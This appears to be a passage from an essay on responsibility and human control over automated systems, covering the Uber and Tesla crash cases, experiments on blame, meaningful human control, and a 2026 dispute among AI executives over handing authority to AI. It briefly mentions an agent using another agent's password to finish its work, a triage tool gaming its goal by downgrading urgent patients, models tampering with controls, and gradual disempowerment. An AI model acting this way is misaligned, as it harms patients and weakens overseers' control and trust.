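The Vasquez case and the Florida case differ too much to support a direct comparison. Vasquez faced a criminal charge, which a prosecutor must prove beyond reasonable doubt and which ends in a conviction or an acquittal. The Florida jury heard a civil claim, which has a lower standard of proof and lets jurors divide fault by percentage. Uber settled its civil claims, so no jury decided its share of responsibility for Herzberg's death. Uber also employed Vasquez to watch the road, whereas McGee was a Tesla customer.

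The safety board and the Florida jury reached quite similar findings, both putting the driver's inattention first and the company's design and management second. If a jury had divided the fault in the Tempe case, it might well have assigned Uber a third or more.

Who was harmed may also matter. In the first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot, the driver had been drinking and the jury cleared Tesla, according to Marquette University Law School. Benavides and Angulo were bystanders, standing next to a parked car. A jury can reject a claim made on a drunk driver's behalf because the driver should have known better, but that reasoning doesn't apply to bystanders.

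A company had also faced criminal charges over automation before. American prosecutors charged Boeing with fraud after the 737 MAX crashes, though the charge concerned what it had told regulators, not the deaths.

Tesla has shown some signs of becoming more willing to settle. It turned down a $60 million settlement before the Benavides trial, according to Fortune's *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict* (2025). Since the verdict, it has settled a suit over a pedestrian killed in a crash involving its Full Self-Driving system (DaSilva, *Tesla Quietly Settles Suit Over Pedestrian Killed By FSD*, 2026). It also settled a case about a collision with a fire truck just before a jury could consider it, according to Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Its Autopilot Fire Truck Case* (2026). The company may now be more wary of jury trials, but it had settled similar cases before the verdict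 too, and a single verdict still under appeal can't establish a trend. The settlements also leave no public finding about who was at fault.

### How people assign blame

Unlike court cases, experiments can hold the facts constant. Edmond Awad and colleagues (2020) described crashes in which a person and an automated car shared the driving. If only one of them made a mistake, participants blamed that one more, whether it was the person or the car. If both made mistakes, participants blamed the car less than the person. This result fits how responsibility was assigned in Tempe, where both made mistakes, and in Key Largo, where the jury found that both had.

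*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) examines how people assign responsibility within a team at a bank. Across four studies, 1,801 people read about a two-member team that processed loans and made a harmful mistake, such as discriminating against applicants. The story didn't indicate which member was at fault. In some versions a person worked with an AI, and in others with a human colleague. Participants then rated that person's responsibility from 0 to 100, either imagining themselves as the person or judging someone else.

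| Study | Whose responsibility | Paired with an AI | Paired with a colleague | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One's own | 47.8 | 40.8 | 0.24 |
| 3 | One's own | 58.9 | 48.5 | 0.52 |
| 4 | One's own | 55.6 | 45.3 | 0.46 |
| 4 | Someone else's | 64.1 | 55.1 | 0.40 |
| 2, serious harm | Someone else's | 65.6 | 51.4 | 0.71 |
| 2, minor harm | Someone else's | 65.0 | 53.8 | 0.60 |

The effect size d measures the difference between the groups in standard deviations. With a d of 0.46, a randomly chosen person paired with an AI would claim more responsibility than a randomly chosen person paired with a colleague about 63% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The effect is moderate, but it appeared in every version. This is surprising because people usually try to shift blame away from themselves, and an unpopular machine seems easy to blame.

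Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the effect to perceived autonomy. Participants thought the AI had less freedom to act outside its role, so they saw the person as the one who could have questioned the decision. How much of a mind they saw in the AI did not explain the result.

The ratings of other people come closest here to testing the moral crumple zone. Observers put more blame on a human who worked with a machine, with no evidence that the person had done anything wrong. However, the stories included only a two-member team, so the studies don't show whether observers would rather have blamed the bank or the software's maker.

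The findings also call for caution because the researchers did not register their plans in advance, and the effect in the first study was barely statistically significant with about 150 people per group. More importantly, participants lost nothing by accepting responsibility in an imaginary bank. A real loan officer who might be dismissed for discrimination could be much keener to blame the program.

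### Vague goals and dishonest results

People may also use a machine to distance themselves from something they know is wrong. Nils Köbis and colleagues (2025) tested this in 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants, reported in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, published in Nature. In the main task, people earned more money for reporting higher die rolls, which gave them a financial incentive to lie.

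When people reported die rolls themselves, about 95% were honest. Others instructed a machine to report for them. When they had to write explicit rules, such as what to report if the die showed a two, about 75% were honest. When they only had to set a goal, somewhere between maximum accuracy and maximum profit, between 12% and 16% were honest.

The difference between the two ways of instructing the machine suggests that avoiding work was not the main motive. Someone who moves a dial towards profit gets the same money as someone who writes "if the die shows two, report six", but without having to state the lie. The stakes were small and nobody in particular was cheated, so the percentages are unlikely to be the same for tax returns or loan files. Still, the gap is large enough to concern any employer who gives an AI agent a target and leaves the method open.

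People took on responsibility in the first set of experiments and seemed to escape it in the second, but these findings don't necessarily conflict because the experiments tested different situations. Nyilasy and colleagues compared an AI teammate with a human teammate, and asked about blame after a mistake that participants had not chosen. Köbis and colleagues compared delegating with acting in person, and measured what people did when they stood to gain. A person could easily be tempted by the chance to give a vague instruction and still accept blame for a bad outcome afterwards.

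In an organisation, the two effects may also fall on different people. Suppose a bank manager tells the lending program to maximise profit, and it starts refusing applicants from poor districts. Perhaps the manager would never have written a rule to refuse them. When the pattern is discovered, the clerk working with the program might feel responsible, and colleagues might agree, even though the manager chose the goal. A bank could reduce this risk by recording who set each goal and requiring that person to state what the program must not do to reach it.

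### Meaningful human control

These cases raise the question of how much control a person needs before it is fair to hold them responsible. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, where critics feared that a machine might kill someone and nobody would be responsible. Liu and Xu trace the phrase to a 2013 report on British weapons by the campaign group Article 36. By 2014 it was central to United Nations discussions of autonomous weapons.

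Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave the phrase a philosophical definition in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They drew on a theory of moral responsibility by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On that theory, people are responsible for an action if it comes from a process of decision that is their own and that responds to reasons, so that a strong enough reason against the action would have made a difference. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turned this into two conditions for an automated system:

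- **Tracking.** The system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that matter to those reasons.
- **Tracing.** At least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do, and recognises that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

Neither condition requires anyone to hold a steering wheel or approve each action. An engineer hundreds of miles away could have meaningful control over a car that reliably responds to the right reasons. Signing every decision would not give a clerk meaningful control if the clerk could not tell good decisions from bad ones.

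The car in Tempe failed the tracking condition. Everyone involved presumably wanted it to avoid hitting pedestrians wherever they crossed, but the software responded to only part of that reason. It did not account for pedestrians away from marked crossings, and it lost track of Herzberg's path whenever it reclassified her. The one-second delay did respond to a human reason, the engineers' wish to avoid false alarms, but it undermined the far more important one of not hitting pedestrians.

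The tracing condition is harder to judge. Vasquez knew she was responsible for watching the road, but a safety driver would not necessarily know how the software handled a pedestrian with a bicycle. Some of Uber's engineers understood the delay, but they relied on the safety driver to make up for it. The condition failed if no single person both understood the danger and accepted responsibility for it. If an engineer or manager did both, the outcome traces back to that person, and prosecuting only Vasquez looks even less complete. Either way, applying the two conditions means examining decisions that Uber made months before the crash.

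### Can anyone measure it?

Critics usually object that nobody can tell when a system meets these conditions. Liu and Xu report that meaningful human control has no universally accepted definition and is not yet part of international humanitarian law, and that the United States has criticised the idea as subjective. Engineers also need to know whose reasons count. A driver late for work has a reason to speed, a pedestrian has a reason to want the car to slow down, and the definition relies on the word "relevant" to choose between them. Understanding also comes in degrees, and the tracing condition does not specify how much is enough.

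Luciano Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2023) tried to make the conditions more concrete by proposing four properties that designers could check. First, a system should have explicit limits on the situations in which it may operate. Second, the people and machines involved should share a compatible picture of the task. Third, a person's responsibility should match their ability and authority to control the system. Fourth, there should be clear links between the system's actions and people who know they are responsible for them. The third property is very close to the consistency rule and has the same main weakness, the lack of a common unit.

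For automated driving, Simeon Calvert and colleagues (2020) suggested that assessors score the tracing condition by rating factors such as how involved a person is in control and how well they understand the vehicle. Scores make designs easier to compare, but assessors could still disagree about the same driver. Lucas Suryana and colleagues (2024) interviewed Tesla drivers to examine how the conditions apply to partly automated cars. Interviews can reveal confusion about who is doing what, but drivers who misunderstand the system may still describe their control confidently.

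To test part of the tracing condition more directly, a company could name the person who is supposed to understand the system, ask them to predict what it will do in a set of situations, and then run it to compare. For Uber's test cars, one situation could have been a pedestrian pushing a bicycle across a dark road, away from any crossing.

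## Should people always keep the last word?

Even after a company finds the person who best understands its system and tests whether that person can predict what it will do, it must still decide whether that person may overrule the system. Keeping "the last word" can mean having the final say over each decision, such as a clerk's right to reverse a loan refusal, or having the authority to change the whole arrangement, such as the bank's right to stop using the program.

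Few people want humans to have the final say over every decision. For example, an F-16 with an unconscious pilot may need to pull up without the pilot's consent to avoid a crash. People disagree about which decisions machines may make without a human veto, and whether humans must at least be able to change what machines are allowed to decide. Most arguments support one of four positions.

### Only people can answer for a decision

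Billings wanted pilots in command partly because the law made them responsible for the flight. The same reasoning can cover any serious decision:

1. Somebody must answer for a decision that seriously affects other people.
2. A machine can't answer for anything. It has no money of its own to pay damages, and punishing it would mean little to a victim.
3. It is unfair to make a person answer for a decision that they had no authority to change.
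4. Therefore a person must have authority over every decision that seriously affects other people.

Liu and Xu argue that if people can show they exercised reasonable control at the critical stage, there is a clear basis for deciding who was at fault, but if they give up control completely, responsibility becomes too vague to enforce. They would still let an AI decide alone on low-risk routine work such as data entry. For medium-risk work, such as moderating online content, it could propose decisions under human supervision. For high-risk work, such as controlling a surgical robot, it could only assist.

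The argument shows that somebody must be accountable, but not that a person must approve each decision. The law often holds people and companies responsible for things they did not personally decide. An employer usually has to pay if its delivery driver carelessly injures someone while working, and a manufacturer may have to pay for a defective product. A bank could be held responsible for its lending program in the same way, without having a clerk approve its decisions. Adding the clerk might even weaken accountability, because the bank could then blame the clerk.

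Defenders can reply that paying for harm is a poor substitute for preventing it. Compensation can't give a wrongly jailed defendant back the lost year, and a rich company may treat damages as a running cost. A person with authority can also listen to the defendant and change the decision, which an insurance policy can't do.

This is a good reply, but it supports a weaker conclusion than the original argument's: the people affected must be able to reach someone with the power to put things right, even if that person didn't approve the decision beforehand. Sorting decisions by risk alone also gives the wrong answer in emergencies, when the stakes are highest and a person has the least time to help.

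### Authority should follow ability

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz asked what could ever justify one party in telling another what to do. His answer in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) was that an authority is normally legitimate if the people it directs are likely to act better on the reasons they already have by following its directives than by working out for themselves what to do. Raz was writing about governments and other human authorities, but the idea extends easily to machines:

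1. An authority is legitimate if the people it directs thereby act better on the reasons they already have.
2. On some tasks, an AI is right more often than its user about what the user has reason to do.
3. On those tasks, a user who treats the AI's answers as binding will act better than one who judges each case alone.
4. Therefore the AI should have authority over the user on those tasks.

Suppose a woman with diabetes has to decide several times a day whether to take extra insulin. An AI is right about this 90% of the time and she is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Out of 100 decisions, they will disagree in about 26. The AI will be right in 18 of those cases (100 × 0.90 × 0.20) and she in eight (100 × 0.10 × 0.80).

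| What she does when they disagree | Right decisions per 100 |
|---|---|
| Follows her own judgement | 80 |
| Tosses a coin | 85 |
| Follows the AI | 90 |

If she gives the AI's opinion the same weight as her own, she is in effect tossing the coin and loses half the benefit of having a better adviser. Raz argued for similar reasons that a legitimate directive should replace a person's own weighing of the reasons it covers, rather than be added as one more reason. She could do better still by recognising the eight cases where she is right, but experiments on people who review machines' decisions suggest this is difficult.

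There can also be cases where she should not defer, even though the AI is more accurate on average. Suppose she goes for a long run every Sunday, which changes how much insulin she needs. The AI is right 95% of the time on the other six days but only 60% of the time on Sundays, for an average of 90%. She is right 80% of the time every day, so on Sundays she should trust herself. Raz's account allows for this because authority can vary with the person and the subject. He suggested that an expert pharmacologist might not be bound by the government's authority on drug safety, though other people would be.

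Someone has to discover that the AI is worse on Sundays. The woman can't do this by judging whether its answers seem right, because on most days her judgement is less reliable than the AI's. She needs an independent measure, such as a blood-sugar reading a few hours later. Many decisions, such as whether to jail a defendant before trial, have no such measure. If only the company that sells the AI has measured its accuracy, a user who defers to the AI is relying on the company's judgement.

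The AI must also be pursuing her goals. If a health insurer supplied it and tuned it to reduce spending on insulin, it might be extremely accurate by the insurer's standard while making her ill. Raz's test would then give it no authority over her. The same goes for a delivery app that minimises late meals. The rider has other reasons, including getting home uninjured, and being good at predicting delivery times doesn't entitle the app to decide how much danger the rider should accept. (The rider's contract may require obedience, but that is a different justification.)

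These are serious objections, since whoever measures the accuracy and chooses the goal seems to hold the authority that the argument gives to the AI. One reply is that people already rely on others to make these judgments about medicines. Hardly any patient can check whether a drug works, but independent testers can, and regulators can forbid a company to sell a drug for a purpose it has not tested. AI systems could go through similar testing and regulation. The comparison works well where results appear quickly and everyone agrees on what counts as a good one, but much less well for decisions such as who should get a loan, where the bank, the applicant and the public want different things.

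Even perfect accuracy wouldn't always justify giving a program the last word. A program might choose a better husband for a woman than she would, and she could still reasonably want to choose for herself. Raz accepted this and limited his account of authority to matters where acting on the right reasons is more important than deciding for oneself. Testing a program's accuracy can't show which matters those are.

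### A right to object, even to good decisions

The philosopher John Danaher uses the word "algocracy" for government through algorithms. In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), he argued that algocracy can make public decisions less legitimate even if it improves them. He modelled the argument on David Estlund's case against rule by experts, which holds that being correct does not by itself give an expert the right to rule.

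Danaher's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Public decisions are legitimate only if the people subject to them can take part in the process and understand it well enough to object.
2. Some algorithmic systems are too complex for those people to understand, and often for the officials who use them.
3. People can't usefully object to a decision if nobody can tell them how the system reached it.
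4. Therefore governing through such systems makes public decisions less legitimate, even when the results are good.

Suppose a city uses a program to decide who gets public housing, and the program finds homes for more of the neediest families than officials did. Nobody at the housing office can say why one family is number 412 on the list, or what would have moved them up. If the program ranked them correctly, they have no complaint under the view that authority should follow ability. On Danaher's view, the city has still wronged them because it rules them through a process they can't question.

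People are hard to understand too. Nobody can observe a judge's thinking, and a tired official may refuse a family a home for one reason and write down another. Voters let central banks set interest rates by methods most voters could not follow. If the family accepts all this, it isn't obvious why they should object to a program that is hard to understand, particularly if it gives them a better chance of a home.

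The usual answer is that a judge has to publish reasons, which a higher court can examine and reject. Those reasons may not describe what went on in the judge's mind, but the ruling has to survive the challenge. This seems to me an accurate account of how courts work, but it changes the argument.

On this view, the wrong depends on the lack of a working appeal, so the city could avoid it by letting a person hear the family's case, correct the facts and change the ranking. Danaher was pessimistic about such remedies. He thought that human reviewers might not keep up with the systems they reviewed, and that giving up the systems would mean losing their benefits.

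A city council can vote on a single handover, such as a housing program, but Jan Kulveit and colleagues are concerned about the combined effect of many. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), they argue that economies, governments and cultures have served people partly because they could not run without them. Employers need workers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers, which gives ordinary people influence beyond their votes and purchases. That influence shrinks if AI can do the work more cheaply.

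Competition then makes each step hard to refuse, because a firm that keeps people in jobs that AI does better will lose business to competitors that don't. When people lose influence in one area, they can also lose it in others. A company that needs few workers can spend its profits on lobbying for rules that suit it, while its former workers have less to bargain with. All of this could happen without a hostile machine or a single foolish decision. Kulveit and colleagues think the result could be permanent.

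Small handovers add up quickly. If people in a government office make all the decisions today and hand a tenth of their remaining decisions to automated systems each year, after ten years they will make about 35% of them (0.9 to the tenth power). The office may have good evidence for each year's handover without anyone having considered whether 35% is enough.

Sceptics can point out that people have handed most of their farming and arithmetic to machines without losing their political influence. Kulveit and colleagues' answer depends on AI being different because it may replace human judgement as well as labour, leaving fewer new jobs for people to move into. This forecast is plausible, but no society has handed enough work and judgement to AI to test it. The historian Yuval Noah Harari has described a related fear, that within 5 to 20 years nobody will understand finance, politics or science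 any more (Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). People might then keep all their current formal rights but not know how to use them.

### People set the goals, machines work within limits

The fourth position divides authority by layer. It draws on Ben Shneiderman, who argued in the 1990s for software that people could understand and control. *HUMAN-CENTERED HUMAN-AI COLLABORATION (HCHAC)* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) explains that Shneiderman rejects the assumption that more automation must mean less human involvement, which underlies one-dimensional scales of automation. He measures automation and human control separately, so a machine can be high on both.

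| | Low human control | High human control |
|---|---|---|
| **Low automation** | Mousetrap | Bicycle |
| **High automation** | Airbag | Digital camera |

A digital camera sets the focus and exposure in a fraction of a second, which used to take skill. The photographer still chooses the subject and the moment, sees the result at once and can change the settings. Applied to AI, the argument is:

1. Deciding what a system is for, and what it must never do, is different from deciding how it does each piece of work.
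2. A machine can therefore take over much of the detailed work while people keep control of its purpose and limits.
3. The purpose and limits should stay with people, because people have to live with the results and answer for them.
4. Therefore people should set the goals and keep change authority, while machines decide within the limits.

Shneiderman's claim holds better for whole jobs than for single decisions. The camera sets the exposure while the photographer keeps control of the picture. If the photographer couldn't change the exposure, they would have less control over that setting, as the older scales predict. This is a reason to divide authority by layer, but somebody then has to choose which decisions belong to which layer.

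Gao and colleagues describe six levels of AI agent, from tools with no AI to systems with memory, emotions and a personality. They hold that an advanced agent may adjust its working goals, but that people should keep the power to set fundamental goals and make critical decisions, however capable the agent becomes. This conflicts with the view that authority should depend on ability, under which a good enough agent would earn the right to make some critical decisions. Gao and colleagues mostly state this limit on agents as a principle instead of arguing for it.

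Goals can also affect the layer below in ways nobody intended. A hospital might tell its triage tool to reduce waiting times for urgent patients, and the tool could achieve this by classifying fewer patients as urgent. The managers would have set the goal, and the tool would have stayed within its limits.

A deeper problem is that the power to take back control is useless if nobody can still do the work. Suppose the hospital has relied on its triage tool for ten years. The board can switch it off at any time, but the nurses who used to sort patients without it have retired, their successors have had little practice, and the department has half as many staff. Patients would die if the tool were switched off, so the board will never do it. The board has full change authority over the tool but almost no control, which breaks the rule that authority should not exceed ability.

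The hospital can maintain that ability if it pays for it. It could turn the tool off for one shift a month, with extra staff on duty, and measure how long patients wait and how many the nurses put in the wrong category. If the results were bad, the board would learn, while it still had time to hire and train people, that its authority had become a formality. Where no human could do the work, such as steadying an unstable jet, a second, independent system may be a better fallback than a person.

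This answers the objection for one hospital, but drills cost money every month and may look wasteful for years. A hospital that skips them will seem more efficient than one that runs them. Kulveit and colleagues describe this competitive pressure, so the fourth position probably works only if regulators or insurers require the drills.

### The AI companies' dispute in 2026

In the autumn of 2026, executives at the largest AI companies argued publicly about these questions. Microsoft began in September with a 37-page draft of Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, which it intends to guide its models from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, described it to Reuters as a constitution of sorts for the company's future models, according to *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI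 Under Human Control* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026).

Microsoft's draft AI code of conduct ranks human control above a model's capability, its autonomy and finishing the task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). Models must accept being shut down, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. For example, an agent that lost its access with ten files left in a bank's backlog would have to leave them unfinished instead of using another agent's password.

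Microsoft's draft AI code of conduct is closest to dividing authority by layer, since the model works freely until it reaches a limit that people have set. It rejects the idea that authority should grow with ability, at least where the two conflict. It fits the accountability argument less well, because Microsoft seems more concerned with danger than with blame. The draft calls containing, controlling and aligning superintelligence "one of the greatest challenges humanity has ever faced" (MediaPost's *Microsoft Releases AI Code Of Conduct Draft* (2026)). Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, so there was no evidence of how well a model would follow it.

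Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, gave a fuller argument in October in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (2026). He compares an AI model to a powerful employee with access to important systems. Such an employee can do harm without malice, by making a mistake or coming under someone else's influence. Companies already deal with this risk by checking identities, limiting access and keeping records, and Nadella wants them to treat models the same way.

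In the essay, Nadella makes the accountability argument: "We simply can’t outsource responsibility for what intelligence does on our behalf." A promise from a model's supplier does not relieve the company using the model of that responsibility. His practical proposals belong to the layered view. He wants to "separate the supply of intelligence from the authority over it" by keeping the controls outside the model, where it can't tamper with them. No model should be the only check on its own work, and an authorised person should always be able to pause or shut one down in the middle of a task.

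But Nadella's main reason, which none of the four arguments states outright, is that nobody can yet trace a model's behaviour to particular training data or settings, so nobody can be sure what it will do. This reason would weaken if researchers learned to verify models reliably, whereas the accountability argument would not. The proposals also depend on people being able to use the human-readable evidence that Nadella wants every meaningful action to leave, and an agent may take thousands of actions a day. If other models read the records instead, the company may end up with what the essay calls "nested black boxes". Microsoft sells software for controlling access to company systems, so the advice suits its business, though it may still be good advice.

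In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, published by Axios on 25 November, Mills (2026) cited unnamed sources who said that some Anthropic employees had come to expect people to give superintelligent systems authority, and to think that in many cases people should, provided it is done safely. As Mills describes the reasoning, once an AI had proved better than people at curing diseases or preventing disasters, insisting on human control would be irrational, or even unethical. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars, arguing that people should drive less once the evidence shows that the cars are safer.

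This is nearly the same as the argument from ability, and the same questions apply to it. Crash statistics can show that a car drives more safely, because nearly everyone agrees that crashes are bad, but people disagree about what it means to distribute a country's wealth better, so no similar statistic could show that an AI does so. The reported view also mixes a prediction with a recommendation. Dean Ball of OpenAI told Axios that the view was extremely common among people who work on AI safety, but added, "People don't always think it's good. Some people do."

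Mills also quoted earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In February Amodei said that "we really want to turn it over" to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". In 2024 he imagined AI systems leading research projects, in which "they’ll be ordering humans" or other AI systems around. But he also said there would be "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", even if humans made worse decisions. That remark is close to the limit Raz put on his theory, that on some matters deciding for oneself is more important than getting the answer right.

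Executives at rival companies were already defending human control without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote, "We should not be okay with a ‘handover’ of society to AI." Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said, "I want people to have the agency over the future." Both statements resemble the third position, with its concern for people's influence over how they are governed, but they are too short to show which tasks either man would reserve for people.

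Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to "surrender human free will". Castro reports Amodei's view that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" and that no gain in efficiency or security would justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". Amodei compared the question to old arguments about autocracy, in which a ruler's efficiency does not justify taking away people's power to govern themselves. Here he makes much the same argument as Danaher and Estlund.

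Amodei rejects the argument from ability for government but accepts it for particular tasks, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing a whole program. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) quotes him as saying that giving AI more freedom in such tasks is "clearly desirable in many cases and will save a lot of lives". He also acknowledged that some uses of AI might need to slow down or stop, to give people time to adapt to losing jobs or to keep AI from building its successors with too little supervision.

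The two sides are closer than the headlines suggest. Constantin's *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (2026) reports that Amodei called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea", and Castro reports that Altman had used the same words earlier in November about a gradual handover. Amodei accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". According to Constantin, Suleyman agreed with him about the slogans, although Microsoft could point to its draft code as an attempt to act differently. Axios stood by its reporting, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei's post did not address his earlier remarks. All these companies sell AI to a public that is growing more hostile to it, so each has a commercial reason to sound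 careful.

Amodei's distinction between governing people and completing a task is useful, but many systems do both. A program that ranks families for housing completes a task for the city and governs the families. An AI that leads a research project may complete a task for a university while directing the students. In such cases, whether the people affected can object to a decision and get it changed matters more than whether the work counts as a task.

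AI that helps build the next AI is a harder case because its work affects how much control people will have later. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic said Claude already wrote more than 90% of the company's code in September. Anthropic's staff can still reject any of that code or change how much Claude is allowed to do. How effective this authority is depends on how much of the code they can still understand. A company could test this by planting faults in the code and asking its engineers to find them.
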